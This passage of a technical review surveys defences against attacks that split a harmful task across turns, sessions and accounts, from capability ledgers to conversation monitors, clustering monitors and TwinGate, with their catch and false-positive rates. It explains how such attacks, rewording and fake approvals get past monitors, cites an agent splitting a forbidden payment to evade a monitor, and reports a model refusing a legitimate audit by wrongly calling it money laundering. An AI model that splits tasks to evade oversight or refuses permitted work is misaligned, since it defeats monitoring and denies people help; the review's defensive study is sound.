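These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to detect the forbidden step and stop it. Suppose the AI tutor's policy is that no student may receive proofs of all three lemmas for the exam problem. A violation happens at a definite step, when the tutor releases the third proof, and the tutor's gate controls that step. If the policy is instead that no group of students may put the three proofs together, a violation still happens at a definite step, but it happens in the library, where the gate can neither detect nor prevent it.

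### A gate built on a capability ledger

The capability ledger of Sun and colleagues, which records the pieces that each party has received, can serve as the basis for a gate. Let L(u) be the ledger of party u, and let c(x) be the set of pieces in an answer x. The service also has a list of protected sets, each containing pieces that together complete a forbidden task. When the model drafts an answer x for u, the gate works out what the ledger would be after release:

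L′ = L(u) ∪ c(x).

The gate releases x only if L′ contains no complete protected set. If it releases x, L′ becomes the party's new ledger; otherwise, the ledger stays the same.

If the ledger contains no complete protected set at the start, it never will. Suppose it contains none after n decisions. If the next decision is a refusal, the ledger doesn't change. If it is a release, the ledger becomes L′, which the gate has just checked for complete protected sets. Either way, the ledger contains none after n + 1 decisions, and by induction the same is true after any number. The argument does not depend on how the party words the requests, how long it waits between them or how capable the model is.

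For the exam, the protected set is {A, B, C}. The table follows a student who starts with an empty ledger.

| The student asks for a proof of | Ledger if the gate releases it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A | {A} | Release |
| Lemma B | {A, B} | Release |
| Lemma C | {A, B, C} | Refuse |
| Lemma C, reworded | {A, B, C} | Refuse |
| Pythagoras' theorem | {A, B} | Release |

The gate has therefore held the student to the university's 20-line minimum across all her answers, which separate proofs about each answer could not do.

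Another student who asks only for lemma C gets it. This is the ledger's advantage over a per-request safeguard, which would have to refuse one of the three lemmas to everyone. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a hypothetical gate that could see who pools the answers stopped every attack without refusing any harmless request.

That result depends partly on defining harmless users as people who never collect a complete set. A student revising the whole chapter may well ask for A, B and C, and the gate will refuse whichever lemma she asks for last. The university could make exceptions for people it trusts, such as the lecturer who writes the model solutions, and it could delete the protected set once the exam is over. A service that protects against weapons development has no such end date. If it deletes old entries to save space or protect privacy, its proof no longer covers someone who waits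 long enough between requests.

The gate also has to process a party's requests one at a time. Otherwise, it could check each of two simultaneous requests against the ledger {A} and give the student both B and C.

Timing is a problem within a single answer too. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a gate that finds a protected piece near the end can't take back the beginning. It could hold back the whole answer until it is checked, but users would have to wait. Sun and colleagues' defence instead decides from the request, based on the pieces an ideal answer would contain. This avoids the delay, but the ledger will sometimes record help that the user never got because the model's answer was wrong.

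Refusals can leak information here as well. When the gate refuses C to a student who has A and B, it confirms that the three belong together. If the list of protected sets is secret, each such refusal reveals a little of it. Publishing the list would prevent this, but would also show everyone which pieces to collect. That hardly matters for an exam, but for a dangerous task, knowing how the pieces fit together may be a large part of the difficulty.

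### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is about the ledger, and it extends to the world only if the list of protected sets is complete, the gate correctly identifies the pieces in each answer, and the ledger matches the pieces held by the people who will use the answers. An auditor for a salary database can meet the first two conditions with almost no effort, because the secrets are the entries in one column and each question names the people it covers. An AI service has to work out which sets need protecting and which pieces each answer contains.

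A complete list would have to include every forbidden task and every way of completing it. The exam problem shows how easy it is to miss a way. In 1837, Dirichlet proved that a sequence with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ..., contains infinitely many primes whenever its first term and its step have no common factor. The exam theorem is a special case, so a student with a proof of Dirichlet's theorem doesn't need A, B or C. A gate that protects only {A, B, C} would let her have that proof. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematics by assuming that the listed pieces are the only route to each task.

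The gate could instead try to check for itself whether the released answers make the forbidden task too easy. For the exam, it would have to search for short proofs that use what the student already has, and such searches can become too slow to be practical, as auditing can. For a task in biology or engineering, there may be no precise statement of what to search for.

The pieces are hard to identify correctly because the same help can take many forms. Suppose a student asks for a version of lemma B for the product of just two numbers. The gate might not recognise it as lemma B, but she can apply the result repeatedly to get the full lemma. An answer can also contain half a piece, which a ledger of whole pieces would not record.

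Current models are better at recognising sensitive topics than at judging whether a set of pieces is complete. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, five of eight scoring methods separated requests for protected pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. A language model judging whether a small group of requests would complete a task had an AUC of only 0.758 over 120 cases. To catch every group that would complete a task, it would also have had to flag 48.3% of the groups that would not. An exact rule that relies on such a model can fail whenever the model misjudges a group.

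The salary auditor can't meet the third requirement either. The student's ledger leaves out whatever she learned from a textbook, a friend or another company's chatbot. The auditor kept an accurate record for each of the two analysts who met for lunch, but neither record included what they told each other. Dobkin and colleagues counted outside knowledge as part of what the user knows at the start, but whoever runs the database still has to estimate how much that is.

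The proof still holds if every mistake is on the cautious side. The service could list sets that might not be harmful, record a piece whenever an answer might contain it, and treat people as one party whenever they might share answers. The ledger would then overstate what each person has. But the service would refuse honest users more often, and treating people as one party could affect nearly all of them, because almost any two customers might share answers. When Sun and colleagues used a single exact ledger for all users, it refused about 22% of matched controls. Separate ledgers for each group of requests that the service could link stopped none of the attackers who used a new identity for every request.

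## Which defences judge a whole conversation?

Defences that read a whole conversation, or a whole run of an AI agent, rely on a model's judgement. Unlike a capability ledger, they don't need a list of the pieces that complete each forbidden task, and no service has such a list for everything it wants to prevent. One of the most thoroughly tested of these defences stopped about four in five recorded attacks. But it also blocked one in six harmless conversations on similar subjects, and attackers who kept trying succeeded about two thirds of the time.

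### Judging the requests so far

The simplest such defence has a model reread all of a user's requests each time a new one arrives, and blocks the user if the requests look harmful together. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. In the exam example, the monitor would read the request for lemma A, then those for A and B, then all three, and could then block the student.

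The monitor doesn't use the tutor's answers, so it can run before the tutor writes anything. Sun and colleagues point out that a check adds no visible delay if it finishes while the model is still processing the request, before the first word of the reply. But the monitor has no record of what the student received, so the request for B still counts against the student even if the tutor declined to prove B.

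In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a sequential monitor on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it stopped 58.8% of attacks in time but also blocked 35.2% of harmless conversations. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 16.9% and 10.2%. The researchers were comparing the monitor with their own competing system, so the monitor's designers might have achieved better results with it.

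### Blocking the answer that completes the task

The system that Shen and colleagues built, TurnGate, also reads the answers. At each turn, the guarded model drafts a reply, and TurnGate decides whether to deliver it. Let xₜ be everything said before turn t, together with the new question and the draft reply. Let Suff(xₜ, g) be 1 if this is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g, and 0 otherwise. The ideal moment to block is

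t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1.

A harmless conversation has no such turn. Suppose the exam student has proofs of A and B and asks for C. TurnGate should let the tutor's draft through if it is only a general hint and block it if it is a full proof.

TurnGate isn't told what g is. Shen and colleagues trained it on examples made by an automated attacker, which pursued 400 harmful goals in conversation with commercial models and backtracked whenever a line of questioning failed. A language model judged at which turn the attacker had learned enough, and that turn became t*. The training data also covered 400 harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had up to 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

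The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to predict the right decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking exactly at t* and penalise it for blocking too early, missing t* or interrupting a harmless conversation. The table shows results on goals that were not in the training data. An attack counts as stopped if the monitor blocked at or before t*.

| Monitor | What it reads | Attacks stopped (%) | Harmless conversations blocked (%) |
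|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | Requests | 58.8 | 35.2 |
| General monitor, GPT-5.2 | Requests and answers | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Requests and answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Requests and answers | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| TurnGate | Requests and answers | 82.3 | 16.6 |

A monitor that blocked conversations at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The general monitor, which received the full conversation and instructions but no special training, did barely better than that. Llama Guard 3 also had the whole conversation but let almost everything through, since access to the history does little for a classifier that looks only for openly harmful text.

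The labels for individual turns also mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on whether each whole conversation was harmful, it stopped 91.1% of attacks but blocked 39.1% of harmless conversations. TurnGate blocked half of the attacks it stopped before t*, so even its timing is not very precise. Early blocking does no harm when the user is an attacker, but it suggests TurnGate often reacts to a suspicious conversation rather than to the answer that completes the task.

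TurnGate's false-positive rate of 16.6% would be far too high for general use. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack and the rest resembled the harmless ones in the test, it would block about 200 harmless conversations for each attack it stopped. The rate should be much lower on everyday traffic, because the researchers chose harmless goals that are easy to confuse with harmful ones. A version trained and tested only on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of attacks. A version trained only on cybersecurity did much worse on chemistry, blocking 26.1% of harmless conversations and missing 41.2% of attacks.

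The recorded attackers could not react to TurnGate, so Shen and colleagues also ran the automated attacker against it live. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with five attempts per goal, and on just under 68% with 25. Against a monitor that infers the user's intent without reading the answers, it succeeded on about 77% with 25 attempts. The test set has only about 60 harmful goals, so the difference between the two defences is five or six goals. TurnGate had also learned from conversations produced by the same automated attacker, and it helped less against a different one.

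Not all of the test conversations are clear examples of task splitting. In one published conversation, the user openly asks in the third request for help with a phishing site (a fake website for stealing from its visitors), which a safeguard that checks each request separately could have refused. This conversation is closer to gradual escalation than to a request for lemma C.

### Keeping the record separate from the judgement

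Long conversations are harder to judge, particularly when most of the text is unrelated to the task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes a difficult set of split tasks in which every second request is harmless and unrelated.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the records of AI agents, where the possible wrongdoer is the agent rather than the user. The agent has to read a user's emails, work out how much she owes her friends and pay them. A monitor then reads the agent's actions and their results and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In one type of violation, the agent splits a large forbidden transfer into three smaller payments, with harmless messages in between.

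The researchers lengthened some records to more than 50,000 tokens by adding searches of emails and files. They compared records that contained a violation with nearly identical ones that did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a whole record and scored it directly, the average scores of the two groups were almost the same for the longest records. Above 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors sometimes scored the innocent records higher than those with violations.

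In their alternative, one model reads everything and writes a short, neutral list of relevant facts, such as the amount and recipient of each payment. A second model receives only this list and scores it against the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points in the longest records for most types of violation. The weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex types.

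The neutral wording also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess nearly all of the divided payments, often because it wrongly treated the task as a request to help with money laundering, but it did not refuse to extract a list of facts. The drawback of neutral wording is that the second model sometimes failed to detect anything wrong with a list of ordinary-looking payments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary monitor. The two-step method's first model had separate instructions for each type of violation, whereas the ordinary monitor had one general prompt. Under that prompt, actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, even though several of the violations were payments the user had not authorised. Yang and colleagues also report differences in average scores, from which an operator can't work out how many innocent runs a given threshold would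 flag. They inserted the violations into existing records, so no agent had a chance to adapt. The first model still has to read the whole record, and the second adds another call.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

The exchange classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* can stop an answer partway through if its score gets too high, so they don't have to withhold an answer until it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues trained their final version not to treat a harmless opening as harmful merely because something harmful came later.

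That version has two stages. The first is a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway. If its score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of requests reached the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it used 3.5% as much computing power as the older pair of classifiers. Some of those requests may have been attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless requests it would have refused was at most slightly above 0.05%.

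The system also held up well against people who adapted. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found one that worked on all eight. (Experts outside the testing programme did manage this against an earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.)

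These results are much stronger than TurnGate's, but they measure something easier to define. Each of the eight questions was itself forbidden, so a successful attack had to end with an answer that the classifier was trained to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether the classifier could detect several permitted answers that together amounted to a forbidden one.

### Guards and agents on DecompBench

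Current guard models flag few of the pieces of a split task when they judge each piece separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested three guards on all 1,522 subtasks in its benchmark of split tasks, DecompBench, giving them one subtask at a time. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the subtasks harmless, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. Even if every flagged subtask had belonged to a different task, each guard would have flagged a subtask in only 16% to 21% of the 253 tasks.

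Each guard agreed with a human labeller at least 94% of the time on the sample that the person also labelled, so the low number of flags mostly reflects how harmless the pieces look. The exercise was meant to check that property of the benchmark's data, not to test the guards as defences.

The agents refused at most 16.6% of the split tasks, but this result doesn't test a conversation-level defence either, because the researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask. Nobody has yet shown how well a monitor like TurnGate would do on these tasks if it could read all the subtasks together.

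### Requests or answers, transcripts or summaries

Shen and colleagues credit much of TurnGate's success to reading the answers as well as the requests, but their results don't clearly support this. Answers should help a monitor, because a request for C is harmless if the tutor doesn't provide a useful proof. Yet when both monitors used GPT-5.2, the one that read only requests separated attacks from harmless conversations better than the one that also read the answers. The two had different instructions, so the answers may not have caused the difference. The comparison does suggest that much of TurnGate's lead came from its training. The main results include no version trained on requests alone, so they don't show how much reading the answers added.

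More direct evidence comes from a different kind of harm. *HRGuard* (2026) tested gates against users who wanted help manipulating people in their relationships. When users asked plainly, a gate before the answer and a gate after it both stopped nearly all harmful help. When they reworded their requests to get past the gate, between 5.2% and 11.6% of attackers got harmful help through the earlier gate, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.4% through the later one. Attackers have less control over the wording of a useful answer than over the wording of their request. The later gate's advantage may be smaller for split tasks, because their answers look harmless too.

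A service can use both. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) puts three checks before the model answers and a fourth on the answer, so the service can refuse some requests without generating a reply. It also cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn is not enough to judge a conversation. In the exam example, the three harmless requests would have a low average risk however well they fit together.

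Whether a monitor should read the full transcript or a summary seems to depend on length and on what the summary preserves. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, found that harmful conversations were easiest to distinguish when the model had the full history. Compressing the conversation into a single message generally made this harder for attacks that included gradual escalation. Shen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise each conversation before a guard model read it, but Llama Guard still stopped only 1% of attacks, and Qwen3Guard did slightly worse than without the summary. Yang and colleagues' lists of facts worked better, but their records were very long, and their first model had information about which facts would matter.

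The right time to block depends on whether the partial result is harmful. Lemmas A and B don't solve the exam problem, so the tutor can safely wait until the student asks for C. But an agent that changes a company's records may do damage at every step. On DecompBench, Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks but made 61.9% of all the changes they required. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent often does something harmful, such as accessing passwords, well before the step that completes the task. An agent monitor that waits for t* would therefore often act too late.

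### When the conversation starts again

All of these methods work only if the record they read contains the relevant pieces. Sun and colleagues make this point about the sequential monitor, TurnGate and *Paranoid Monitors*, which got their good results in tests where the monitor saw the whole history of answers that someone could combine. A better judge or a longer memory helps only with the pieces in the record.

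Each new conversation starts a new record. If the student gets lemmas A and B in one conversation and C in another, even a perfect monitor would find no completed task in either record. Some people split a task this way innocently, because they revise on different days, while others do it deliberately, like the weapons developers in Anthropic's 2026 report. To connect the three lemmas, the service would have to know that both conversations came from the same student.

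## Which defences connect requests across sessions and accounts?

Several research systems keep a record of requests after a conversation ends. Some link requests by account, which fails when an attacker opens a second account. Others link requests with related meanings regardless of who sent them, which can also connect requests from unrelated users. In their designers' own tests, most of these systems caught between 65% and 87% of split tasks. The main obstacle to using them is the number of harmless users they would interrupt.

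Attackers can succeed more often just by sending each piece of a harmful task in a new session. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same pieces of two harmful tasks in three ways. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished task. The effect varied by model, and splitting made no real difference for two of the nine.

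### A shortlist of suspicious requests for each account

The simplest way to extend a conversation monitor to a whole account is to give it the user's latest requests from all sessions. Brown and colleagues tried this with a window of fewer than 100 requests. It worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. But an attacker can send many harmless requests between the pieces of a harmful task, so that the earlier pieces drop out of the window.

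Their improved version scores how suspicious every request is, using the Llama Guard 3 classifier they had trained on some of the attack's own data. It keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a model reads the buffer and labels the user as harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses everything the user asks from then on.

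The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. With the buffer, the trained Llama Guard distinguished harmful users from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 without it. For Llama 3 70B, the AUC was 0.86 with the buffer and 0.71 without it. The figures without the buffer appear to come from scoring single requests, so they don't show how much better the buffer is than the window.

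Harmless requests also weaken the buffer. For a rough estimate, suppose a user has sent 400 requests, of which ten are pieces of a harmful task, and the scores of the pieces and the harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76. About three of the ten pieces would score high enough to enter the buffer, along with 27 harmless requests. The user's last 30 requests would contain fewer than one piece on average, so the buffer is an improvement. But the model that reads it still has to distinguish three pieces from 27 harmless requests that look just as suspicious. In the tests, diluting the history this way considerably raised the false-positive rate for users with every classifier.

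### A record of what each account has received

A suspicion score works poorly for pieces that look innocent. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, instead records what a user has received, much like a capability ledger. Experts first list the pieces that each type of attack requires. A language model then reads the answers from each session, but not the user's requests, and marks each piece as present (1) or absent (0).

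For the exam problem, a session that produced lemma A would be (1, 0, 0), a later session that produced A again and B would be (1, 1, 0), and one that produced C would be (0, 0, 1). The user's record has a 1 wherever any session has a 1, so after these three sessions it would be (1, 1, 1). Repeated pieces and unrelated sessions don't change the record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a chosen fraction of the pieces for some attack, so a service can act before the user has all of them.

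On 336 test histories, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks. A detector that evaluated each session separately caught 44.6%. Another detector, which selected the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and evaluated them together, caught 72.0%. If half of the histories were attacks, Magnet caught about five more than this second detector, too few to show that it is better.

Copying one attack session many times hurt the 20-message detector more than Magnet. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies filled its shortlist, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Adding harmless sessions hardly affected either. Brown and colleagues found the opposite for their buffer, perhaps because their harmless requests were much closer in subject to the harmful ones.

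About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but that figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the histories were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. With the same error rates, only about 2% of its flags would be correct if one in a thousand users were an attacker.

Experts must also break an attack into pieces before Magnet can detect it. The test covered only two attacks, phishing and a simple incendiary weapon. Every attacker in the test used a single user ID and did not try to adapt.

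### Grouping similar conversations from any account

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* does not need to know who sent a request. It handles each new one in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar numbers.
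3. The system looks for the closest cluster of earlier conversations and starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations in order of score and discards duplicates.
4. If the new conversation looks suspicious, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. This judge decides whether to allow the request.

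A cluster has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of them are above a minimum. Suppose three accounts ask the tutor for lemmas A, B and C. Each conversation scores 0.3, which is above the minimum, and the threshold for the sum of the three highest scores is 0.8. No single score would cause a refusal, but they add up to 0.9, so all three conversations go to the judge. It is instructed to treat related steps in different sessions as stronger evidence of misuse than repetition within one session.

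The researchers tested the monitor on 50 campaigns in which a weak model directed stronger agents through cybersecurity exercises, each agent in a fresh conversation. They mixed the campaigns with harmless conversations, mostly records of coding agents and web assistants. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. For comparison, they also tested a standard monitor that used the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, but judged one conversation at a time.

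| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (%) | Harmless conversations refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100, looser settings | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100, looser settings | Clustering | 85.0 | 4.30 |

The clustering monitor did better than the standard monitor in every comparison, but its lead of about 11 points in the middle rows is only five or six campaigns out of 50. The standard monitor sees one conversation at a time, so it could catch 55% to 75% of campaigns only if many of the pieces looked suspicious on their own. It would catch fewer if the pieces were better disguised, and the clustering monitor might too, because the same suspicion scores determine which clusters it examines.

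### What a false-positive rate of 1.47% means

In the test with a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, the stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The monitor refused 1.47% of the harmless ones, or about 400. Even if it had refused all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of its refusals would have been of harmless ones. If the 272 conversations made up the 50 campaigns, the monitor refused about 12 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught.

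Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and ten of them belong to an attack. At the same false-positive rate, the monitor would refuse about 14,700 harmless conversations to catch at most ten harmful ones. People could review the flagged conversations before the service refuses any, but at five minutes each, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 1,200 hours, and an attack could finish in the meantime.

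These figures could be too high for ordinary traffic. The harmless conversations in the test included a lot of software work, which is easier to confuse with hacking than a recipe request is, and the judge's instructions were deliberately strict about cybersecurity. A service could restrict the monitor to areas where a missed attack would be very harmful. Raising the thresholds would also reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more campaigns.

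### Speed and attackers who adapt

The researchers report that their monitor detects attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, but this figure comes from the looser settings, under which the monitor refused about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. Among the slowest cases, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before the monitor stopped them, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The calculation counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching a given campaign sooner.

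Most users would notice little delay because the system compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every earlier conversation. Only about 1% of requests took noticeably longer, mainly because of the judge.

For two months, six testers tried to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, open new accounts and clear its memory. They made more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. The tests showed that changes in vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory so long that they caused false alarms. The final version therefore searches a group of related clusters, removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious material.

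The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the judge with fake approvals or fake classifier results. Unexpectedly, it helped against ordinary jailbreaks too. Testers who failed usually tried a variation from another session or account, so similar attempts accumulated in the same clusters, and the monitor flagged later attempts more often. More text from a single conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

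This partly reverses the advantage that retries give an attacker. An attacker loses almost nothing when a stateless safeguard refuses a request, but with this defence each failure leaves evidence that makes the next attempt easier to recognise. The effect would be weaker against someone who makes few attempts or changes the approach completely each time. The researchers say that an attacker who works hard at disguising a task can still complete parts of it.

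### Teaching a model which requests share a goal

Ordinary embeddings group texts by subject, but the pieces of one task can have very different subjects. A robot builder might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, and an ordinary embedding could place each question closer to other people's questions than to the builder's other two. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place requests with the same harmful goal close together. Their system uses no information about accounts, addresses or sessions.

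The training pulls all pieces of the same harmful goal towards one another and towards the original undivided request, and pushes them away from everything else. It does not pull harmless requests together, because questions about a shared innocent topic would then form tight groups that look like attacks.

TwinGate compares each request with all earlier ones in two ways. An ordinary embedding model, which the researchers left unchanged, measures similarity in literal meaning, and the trained model measures similarity in apparent goal. Let a be the highest literal similarity to any earlier request and b the highest goal similarity. With thresholds α and β, the rule is:

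- if a > α, repeat the decision made on the matching request;
- otherwise, block if b > β and allow if not.

The first piece of a task gets through because nothing matches it yet. On average, TwinGate first blocked a request at piece 2.65, so the attacker typically had one or two answers by then. Requiring two or three matching earlier requests would make the rule more cautious about blocking, but requiring three cut the share of attacks caught from 77% to 51%.

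The dataset contains 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful goals. The researchers tested on goals that were not in the training data. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a similar catch rate, a sequential monitor that reads a fixed window of requests blocked more than 10% of harmless requests.

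The 0.2% rate is per request, whereas the clustering monitor's 1.47% is per conversation. The two are closer than they look, because if errors were independent, a harmless conversation of ten requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrong block. A user who sent 400 harmless requests over several months would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, the errors probably affect people who work near sensitive subjects more often, while most other users never see one.

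TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. Rewording every request raised the rate to 16%, and an attacker who knew the model's weights and optimised the wording against it reached 18%. More attempts didn't help, partly because TwinGate stores failed attempts and uses them to recognise later ones, much as the clustering monitor does. The researchers tried to pollute its memory so that it would block harmless users, but the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2% of requests.

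The literal-similarity step could cause trouble with dual-use requests. TwinGate will treat everyone who asks for lemma B in nearly the same words as it treated the first student who asked, so it will either allow the student with the exam problem or block the honest students. The test gives little information about this because the researchers had removed duplicate requests. Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor with many honest requests for the same pieces, and both did far worse.

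TwinGate is fast enough for a busy service. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for classifiers of around seven billion parameters, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.3 seconds. But one processor can hold only about 6 million past requests, which is an hour of traffic at that speed. When TwinGate merged similar old entries, it kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic, so the same memory would cover about four hours. An attacker can wait days between requests, and covering that long a period would take more hardware.

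### Retrieving related requests for a judge

TwinGate blocks a request because it resembles an earlier one, without working out what the two would accomplish together. In their study of cross-session attacks, Liao and colleagues propose a defence that adds this step. A small embedding model, also trained to match requests by goal, retrieves the earlier requests most likely to belong with the new one. A language model then reads all of these requests together, infers the most likely task and labels it harmful or harmless.

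The IntentAlign-MiniLM retriever has 22 million parameters. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, the retriever's ten best matches included 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task. The best ordinary embedding model, which is more than 25 times as large, found 58.8%.

The judge detected many more harmful tasks when it was given more related requests. Qwen3-8B detected 52.1% of the harmful cases with one retrieved request and 74.1% with five. With five requests, about 91% of the cases it labelled harmful were harmful. The larger Qwen3-14B was right more often when it labelled a case harmful, but it detected only 58.5% of the harmful cases.

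Perfect retrieval would not have made the judge reliable either. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B five requests that they knew came from the same task, it recognised only 76.8% of the harmful cases. It missed the rest because it failed to infer the requests' purpose or because the requests did not reveal it.

The collection searched in these tests contained only pieces of larger tasks, so the researchers also tested the retriever with 50,000 real user requests mixed in from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Its top match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar pieces from other tasks for each request. Similar requests with different goals therefore reduced accuracy far more than the volume of unrelated traffic did. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrievers found the right task for only 51.3% to 62.2% of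 harmful pieces, compared with 88.0% to 95.7% of harmless ones.

The WildChat test measured only retrieval, with no judge to label the results, so it gives no false-positive rate for ordinary users. Liao and colleagues warn that a judge could mislabel unrelated requests as a harmful plan when they happen to fit together. They recommend their method for monitoring and for deciding what to examine further, not as a complete defence.

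### What companies disclose

AI companies connect activity across sessions and accounts, at least when they investigate a case, as Anthropic did for the misuse described in its 2026 report. OpenAI also monitors accounts more closely when it rates them as higher risk.

Linking accounts during an investigation is easier than detecting a split task as it happens, because investigators already have a suspect, can take days, and can look for other accounts used in the same way. Anthropic's cases therefore don't show how often its automatic systems would connect harmless-looking requests without a lead, or how often those systems flag harmless accounts.

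Rating accounts, as OpenAI does, can save computing power and spare most users from close monitoring. But a mistaken rating affects many of a user's later requests, not just one as a mistaken refusal does. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know what share of harmless accounts get the higher rating, and how much more often the system catches split tasks from accounts with that rating. A company could estimate the second figure by running simulated campaigns against its own service, as the academic researchers did with theirs.

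Academic researchers can't supply these figures. Liao and colleagues point out that measuring how common cross-session attacks are would require private logs from real services, which they can't access. The harmless traffic in all of these studies comes from public collections, simulated users or recorded agents, so false-positive rates on a company's own traffic could be quite different.

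## How well can any defence do when it cannot tell who combines the answers?

If a service can't tell which accounts share their answers, and can't distinguish an attacker's requests from those of honest users, it can stop a well-split task only by refusing many honest users too. Sun and colleagues proved this in August 2026 for a simplified model of an AI service, then tested ten policies in a simulation. Clustering monitors have done much better in other tests, but the attacks in those tests left traces connecting their pieces.

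### One log, two explanations

Suppose the AI tutor's log for one afternoon contains three requests, each from a new account:

- 2:05, account 1: prove lemma A
- 2:40, account 2: prove lemma B
- 3:15, account 3: prove lemma C

Whether the exam student has opened three accounts or three students who have never met are revising, the tutor sees three linkable groups, meaning sets of requests that it can tell belong together. An access coalition is a person or group that pools answers, so there is one coalition in the first case and three in the second.

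Any rule that decides from the log must treat the two cases alike, because their logs are identical. If it releases all three proofs, someone has solved the exam problem in the first case but not in the second. A rule that refused everything would protect the exam, but the university still wouldn't know which case it was in. The tutor can't learn this from experience either, because a refusal doesn't show whether it stopped a cheat or interrupted someone's revision.

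Further analysis of the log doesn't help. The service computes suspicion scores, embeddings and draft answers from the requests, so identical logs produce identical results. Sun and colleagues prove this for every signal computed from the requests. Filtering draft answers can still reduce what the service reveals, but it can't identify who will share that information. To separate the two cases, the service needs information from outside the log, such as evidence that one person owns all three accounts.

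### The limit for a single attempt

Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defence that cannot tell who combines the answers. It remembers every request, has unlimited computing power, and always recognises which piece of a harmful task each request is for. It also knows which requests the service can link. No real defence with the same information, or less, can do better.

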